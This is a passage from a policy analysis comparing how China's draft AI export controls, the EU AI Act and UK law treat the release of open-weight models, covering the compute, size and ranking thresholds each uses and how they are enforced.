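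The limits can also hurt defenders. Homeland Security News Wire argues that the June restrictions risked wasting the short period in which Americans could use the best models to fix their systems before adversaries had anything similar. It favors giving these tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers also get them. That argument is stronger for a closed model, whose developer can ban the attackers it finds, than for an open-weight model.

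The government could treat the two kinds of model more equally by testing open-weight models too, as Amodei wants. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests a way to do this that would also lead to more American releases. Leading developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The think tank would have the government grant it to those that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. It acknowledges that few models would be able to compete with Chinese ones, safe to publish, and no threat to the developer's intellectual property.

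The constitutional right to free speech would be a further obstacle to a ban on publication. In the 1990s, the government required a licence to publish some encryption software, and Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the requirement was unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that decision to hear the case again, and the government loosened its rules before a final ruling. It is unclear whether judges would treat a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that no person can read, as speech.

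On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing their lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). But Dawn reports that some experts think the government could restrict open models too as they become more powerful. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said that if models like Mythos count as risky, China will not want them to be open either.

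## What have China, the European Union and the United Kingdom done?

None of the three bans open weights as such. In October 2026, China proposed requiring developers to get a licence before sending their largest models abroad, but it promised to grant the licence automatically to anyone who publishes the weights. The European Union imposes binding safety duties on developers of the most powerful models, open or closed, but they don't need its approval before a release. The United Kingdom tests models but has no licensing law.

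### China's draft export rules

China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies has two parts. Companies may not export technologies in the prohibited part, and they need a government licence to export those in the restricted part. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Six of the AI technologies would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

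The ministries took comments until 15 November and do not appear to have issued final rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still described the changes as proposed, although the firm may have written it some weeks earlier.

The prohibited items include AI technology that generates malicious code, adapts it to get past defences and alters it automatically to avoid detection. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban would apply only to technology that reaches set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, lists sandbox escape and self-replication among the abilities the ban covers.

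AI that helps people find vulnerabilities is in the restricted part, because both defenders and attackers need it. A Chinese company could therefore still sell such a tool abroad with a licence.

This line is hard to draw for a general model. GLM-5.3, for example, can both find flaws and write working exploits for them. If officials treated a similar future model as offensive technology, its developer could not publish the weights, because the automatic licence is only for restricted items. If they treated it as a tool for finding vulnerabilities, publication might be little more than a formality.

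Developers therefore have a good reason to reduce a model's hacking ability before they publish it, as Moonshot and Tencent did that autumn. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro only eight days after the draft appeared, too short a time to filter the training data and train a large model. But the company may have known about the draft in advance. The commerce ministry said it had consulted major companies beforehand, according to IThome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

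### Which models would need a licence?

Another restricted item covers the core technology of large models. This includes the weights, saved copies from partway through training, source code, architecture designs, and methods for training and running a model efficiently. A model falls under this item if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations.
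- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

The ministries would accept public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industry platforms, but did not choose a particular ranking, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised ability, its safety, the efficiency of its training or the number of requests it receives.

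Some press reports combined these conditions with a separate rule about training data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) described the restriction as covering models that were trained on "important data" and have either at least 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. On that reading, Moonshot could avoid the rule by not training on such data.

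According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's analysis of the annex to the announcement, a model trained on "important data" needs an export licence whatever its size. "Important data" is a legal category for information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. A model trained on the more sensitive "core data" may not leave China. These rules apply even if the company sends only the weights abroad and keeps the data in China.

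The data rule has two exceptions. The first covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The second covers models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, as long as that data doesn't substantially improve the model's usefulness for research in a core technology, the developer takes security measures, and the model doesn't reproduce the data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the conditions on computing, size and rank still apply to models that qualify for either exception. A 2-trillion-parameter model trained entirely on public web pages would therefore still need a licence.

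### Why size matters more than computing for now

A common estimate of the computing used in training is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters used for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Many Chinese developers use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the model processes each token. This makes *N*, and therefore *C*, far lower than if every parameter were used.

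The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for instance, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, with about 95 billion active at a time. Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. If all its parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough.

ChinaTalk reported that, as of 20 October, nobody had estimated that any released Chinese model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI. But four Chinese models (Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen models) had more than 2 trillion parameters. A developer could avoid the size condition by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, though this wouldn't help if the model reached the top ten.

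Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40% more than the minimum, so it meets at least the size condition. But Moonshot published the weights in July, and Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover already open-sourced models. For K3, Moonshot would need a licence only to export technology it had kept private, such as its training methods. It would also need one for a future model of the same size, even if it planned to publish the weights.

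The size condition misses the Chinese models that have caused the most concern about hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's models, because neither developer had a model above 2 trillion parameters in October. The ranking condition might catch both developers' models. According to Colville, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter at the time. If the condition applied, that model would need a licence because of its popularity, even if no one had shown it to be dangerous.

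### Online services and published weights

The Xinhua reporters Xie and Huang (2026) explain in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that the commerce ministry's basic test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Use through an API doesn't count as such a move, so the same model can fall under different rules depending on how people abroad access it.

| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
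|---|---|
| The developer offers it through an API, an app or a website | No export licence |
| The developer puts a lightweight version on phones or computers | No export licence |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| The developer gives the weights to a foreign customer | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| The developer publishes the weights | Export, with an automatic licence available |
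| The weights were already public | Outside the controls |

These rules do not closely match the risk of misuse. A company would need an ordinary licence to sell its weights privately to one foreign bank, but could get an automatic licence to release them to everyone, including criminals. The difference makes more sense if the government wants to stop foreign companies from buying Chinese technology privately while keeping the benefits of open publication.

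The exemption for online services would also let foreign hackers keep using DeepSeek through its API, since the export rules wouldn't require DeepSeek to stop them. The ministry described the exemption as applying to restricted models, so a company probably couldn't use it to sell a prohibited hacking tool as an online service.

### How automatic is an automatic licence?

The ministry said that companies with an automatic licence could essentially export as soon as they reported. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences. China has long used automatic licences for imported goods, where the wait is usually ten working days. A similar delay would hardly affect a developer and would give defenders little time to prepare.

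The ministry did not mention a safety test when it explained automatic licences, so the system may do little to prevent misuse at first. But Colville argues that it would let officials delay, block or redirect future releases. He points to the rare-earth controls of April 2025, when the ministry disrupted global supplies by processing ordinary licence applications slowly. Beijing would already have the legal power to stop the release of a dangerous model if it decided to.

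One part of Announcement 48 is already binding. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list, including exports they had begun but not finished. They must register when they sell the technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign entity take control of it. The ministry can add other cases. Companies must judge for themselves whether they are covered.

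ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that imposed a similar temporary duty. It is unclear whether publishing weights counts as an export. An open licence allows people abroad to use the technology, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. Companies that register are telling the government what they plan to export, not applying for permission.

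The draft may have encouraged some companies to publish sooner, because the final rules would not cover technology that is already public. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek open-sourced DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently. Colville thinks DeepInfer could have needed a licence under the new rules, since they cover methods for speeding up a leading model. But DeepSeek may have released it then simply because it was ready.

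### Alibaba withholds its newest Qwen model

By mid-November, Alibaba had launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson report this in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, alongside efforts by Moonshot and Tencent to reduce their models' hacking ability.

The draft rules may have influenced the decision. In September, Alibaba said it planned to develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, well above the proposed limit. It won't need an export licence if it offers them only as an online service. But open-source releases are promised an automatic licence, so avoiding the licence requirement is a fairly weak reason to keep the models closed.

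Alibaba also had a commercial reason, since it earns nothing from customers such as Airbnb that download Qwen and run it elsewhere. A company that has gained a large following with free models might well start charging for its best one, even if no government had proposed rules.

### Is Beijing worried about attacks or competitors?

China's commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI "under human control" and stop non-state groups from using it against critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. In early November, the country's top economic planning body said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that month that models would become capable of doing real harm through hacking, and later through biology.

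China has also long used the catalogue as an economic tool. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American business. In 2025, it added technology for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in that field. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong opinion piece, describes the 2026 list as a way to protect the nation's core assets and gain bargaining power against American chip controls.

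The registration duty also fits this commercial reading. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, but the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk argues that the new rules would let the government control similar deals as technology exports, even after a company had moved abroad.

Both motives are probably real, but they explain different parts of the draft. Fear of attacks most easily explains the ban on offensive hacking tools. The items on chip design and solar panels have little to do with hacking, and a ranking based on popularity or training efficiency measures commercial value better than danger. Chinese leaders may not separate the two aims. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security.

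### What the EU's AI Act waives for open models

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. It places four basic duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU:

- Keep technical documentation for regulators.
- Give information to companies that build on the model.
- Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training data.

Open-source developers don't have to prepare the documentation for regulators or the information for other companies. If they are based outside the EU, they also don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data.

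To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to negotiate separate terms. Some recent Chinese licences contain such terms, so those models probably don't qualify even though anyone can download them.

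The waiver ends when a model poses a "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU. Publishing a model gives outsiders much of the information that the waived documents would contain, which is a good reason to exempt open-source developers from producing them. But publication doesn't make the model any less useful to someone planning a cyberattack on a hospital.

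Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission approved in 2025, sets out how to do this. Developers who follow it must always examine four risks, including the risk that the model could help people carry out cyberattacks.

### How the 10²⁵ presumption works

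The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as its size, benchmark results and number of users. So a developer can't be sure of avoiding the extra duties by keeping its training compute just under 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

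The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft. A Chinese model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about the highest estimate as of October 2026, would have used twice the amount that triggers the EU presumption but only a fifth of the amount in China's draft. The EU total also includes later training. This can help the EU rule cover a model such as GLM-5.3, whose improvement came from post-training, but only if the additional computing is enough to take the total past the threshold.

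### What the Commission can enforce

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents and get access to a model to evaluate it. It can tell a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

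Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the EU's AI Act. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out in 2026, so their developers don't get this extra time. The Commission may find it hard to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no business in Europe, but it could still make the company's model harder to get by dealing with European hosts and customers.

### Duties that outlast control of the weights

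Suppose a developer publishes a model above the EU threshold, and criminals use it to break into hospitals in Spain. The developer must track serious incidents, but it can see only what happens on its own service. The code of practice suggests other sources, including user reports, public forums, software repositories and known malware. These might reveal that people are sharing an altered copy, but probably not who is using it against a hospital.

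Correcting the problem is harder still, because even a recall order from the Commission would not affect copies on private machines. The Commission could fine the developer for failing to assess the risk beforehand, which might make other developers more careful.

The rules also leave a gap for modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is nearly 7 × 10²⁴. Removing a model's refusals can take minutes, so someone who does this will almost never reach the threshold.

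The AI Act's safety duties are therefore most useful before an open-weight model is released. Developers must notify the Commission as soon as they know a model will pass the threshold, so officials may hear about it during training. They could then ask how the developers have tested the model and whether they have considered what happens when someone removes the safeguards. But developers can release the model without the Commission's approval.

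The code also relaxes some duties as open-weight models improve. A developer doesn't have to follow the code's security measures against theft for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is sensible for each model, since a thief would gain little, but one developer's decision to publish weights can lower the security standard for others.

### The UK tests models without licensing them

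The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but Britain still has no law that requires a licence or a safety test before a developer releases such a model. AISI works with developers by agreement and can't order a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

AISI can test a model without the developer's help once the weights are public, as it has with several Chinese models. The results come too late to affect whether the developer publishes that model, but they may affect what the developer does with the next one.

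Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to break into a computer, whatever tools the attacker uses, so it covers people who hack with an AI model. The Act also makes it a crime to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. In theory, this could apply to a person who shares a model altered for criminals. It would be much harder to apply to the developer of a general model, because prosecutors have to consider whether the item has widespread legitimate uses.

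The UK government has gone further with models made for one criminal purpose. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed an offence of possessing or distributing AI models optimised to create images of child sexual abuse. Lawmakers can define such a model by its purpose, which they couldn't easily do for models used in hacking.

### RUSI's proposal on investigatory powers

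RUSI's September 2026 report on open-weight models proposed that the UK government clarify investigators' powers. For example, when a suspect runs a model at home, police can't ask a company for the suspect's conversations, as they could with a closed model. They may have to seize the computer or hack into it, and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires a warrant for this kind of hacking.

Cases where an attacker rents a server to run the model are less clear-cut. The company that owns the server may know who pays for it but not see what the customer asks the model. Clear rules about what police can demand from the company, and how quickly, could matter when an attack takes only a few hours.

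Like other kinds of enforcement, better powers would work even against criminals who use models that are already public. But they would also reduce the privacy of people who host their own models, most of whom have nothing to do with crime.

### What triggers each set of rules?

Governments have chosen very different ways to decide when their rules apply.

| Trigger | Where it applies | What follows | Main weakness |
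|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU (10²⁵), California and China's draft (10²⁶) | Safety duties in the EU, disclosure in California, an export licence in China | Misses capable models that took little computing to train |
| Size | China's draft (2 trillion parameters) | Export licence | Developers can stay just below it |
| Rank | China's draft (global top ten) | Export licence | Rankings disagree, and some measure popularity |
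| Capability | China's draft ban on offensive hacking tools; the US order of 2 June | Export ban in China, voluntary testing in the United States | Depends on a reliable test before release |
| Origin | US bans on DeepSeek in government systems | Limits on use | Does not measure what the model can do |
| Criminal conduct | UK computer crime law | Investigation and prosecution | Usually comes after the attack has begun |

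Compute and size are easy to check, and a developer knows both before training ends. But they measure danger only indirectly, and less accurately as developers learn to get more from the same resources. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations in 2027 may be better at hacking than one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ in 2025, yet only the older model would exceed the EU's threshold. The Commission can correct for this by designating the newer model.

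A ranking adjusts automatically as models improve, but it measures a model only against its competitors. There will always be a top ten, even if all ten models are harmless. If twenty models could shut down a power grid, at least ten of them would not be covered. A model can also drop out of the top ten because others have overtaken it, while remaining just as dangerous.

Restricting models based on their country of origin is reasonable when the worry is a hidden backdoor or dependence on a foreign supplier, but it is a poor way to prevent cyberattacks, since attackers can use models from anywhere.

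China's proposed ban on offensive hacking technology is the only rule here that is based on what a model can do and includes a power to stop publication. Capability is more closely tied to the concern about misuse than the other triggers are. The ban's reach would depend on whether officials apply it only to specialised attack tools or also to general models that are good at hacking. If they include general models, China could end up with stricter limits on open weights than the United States or the European Union.
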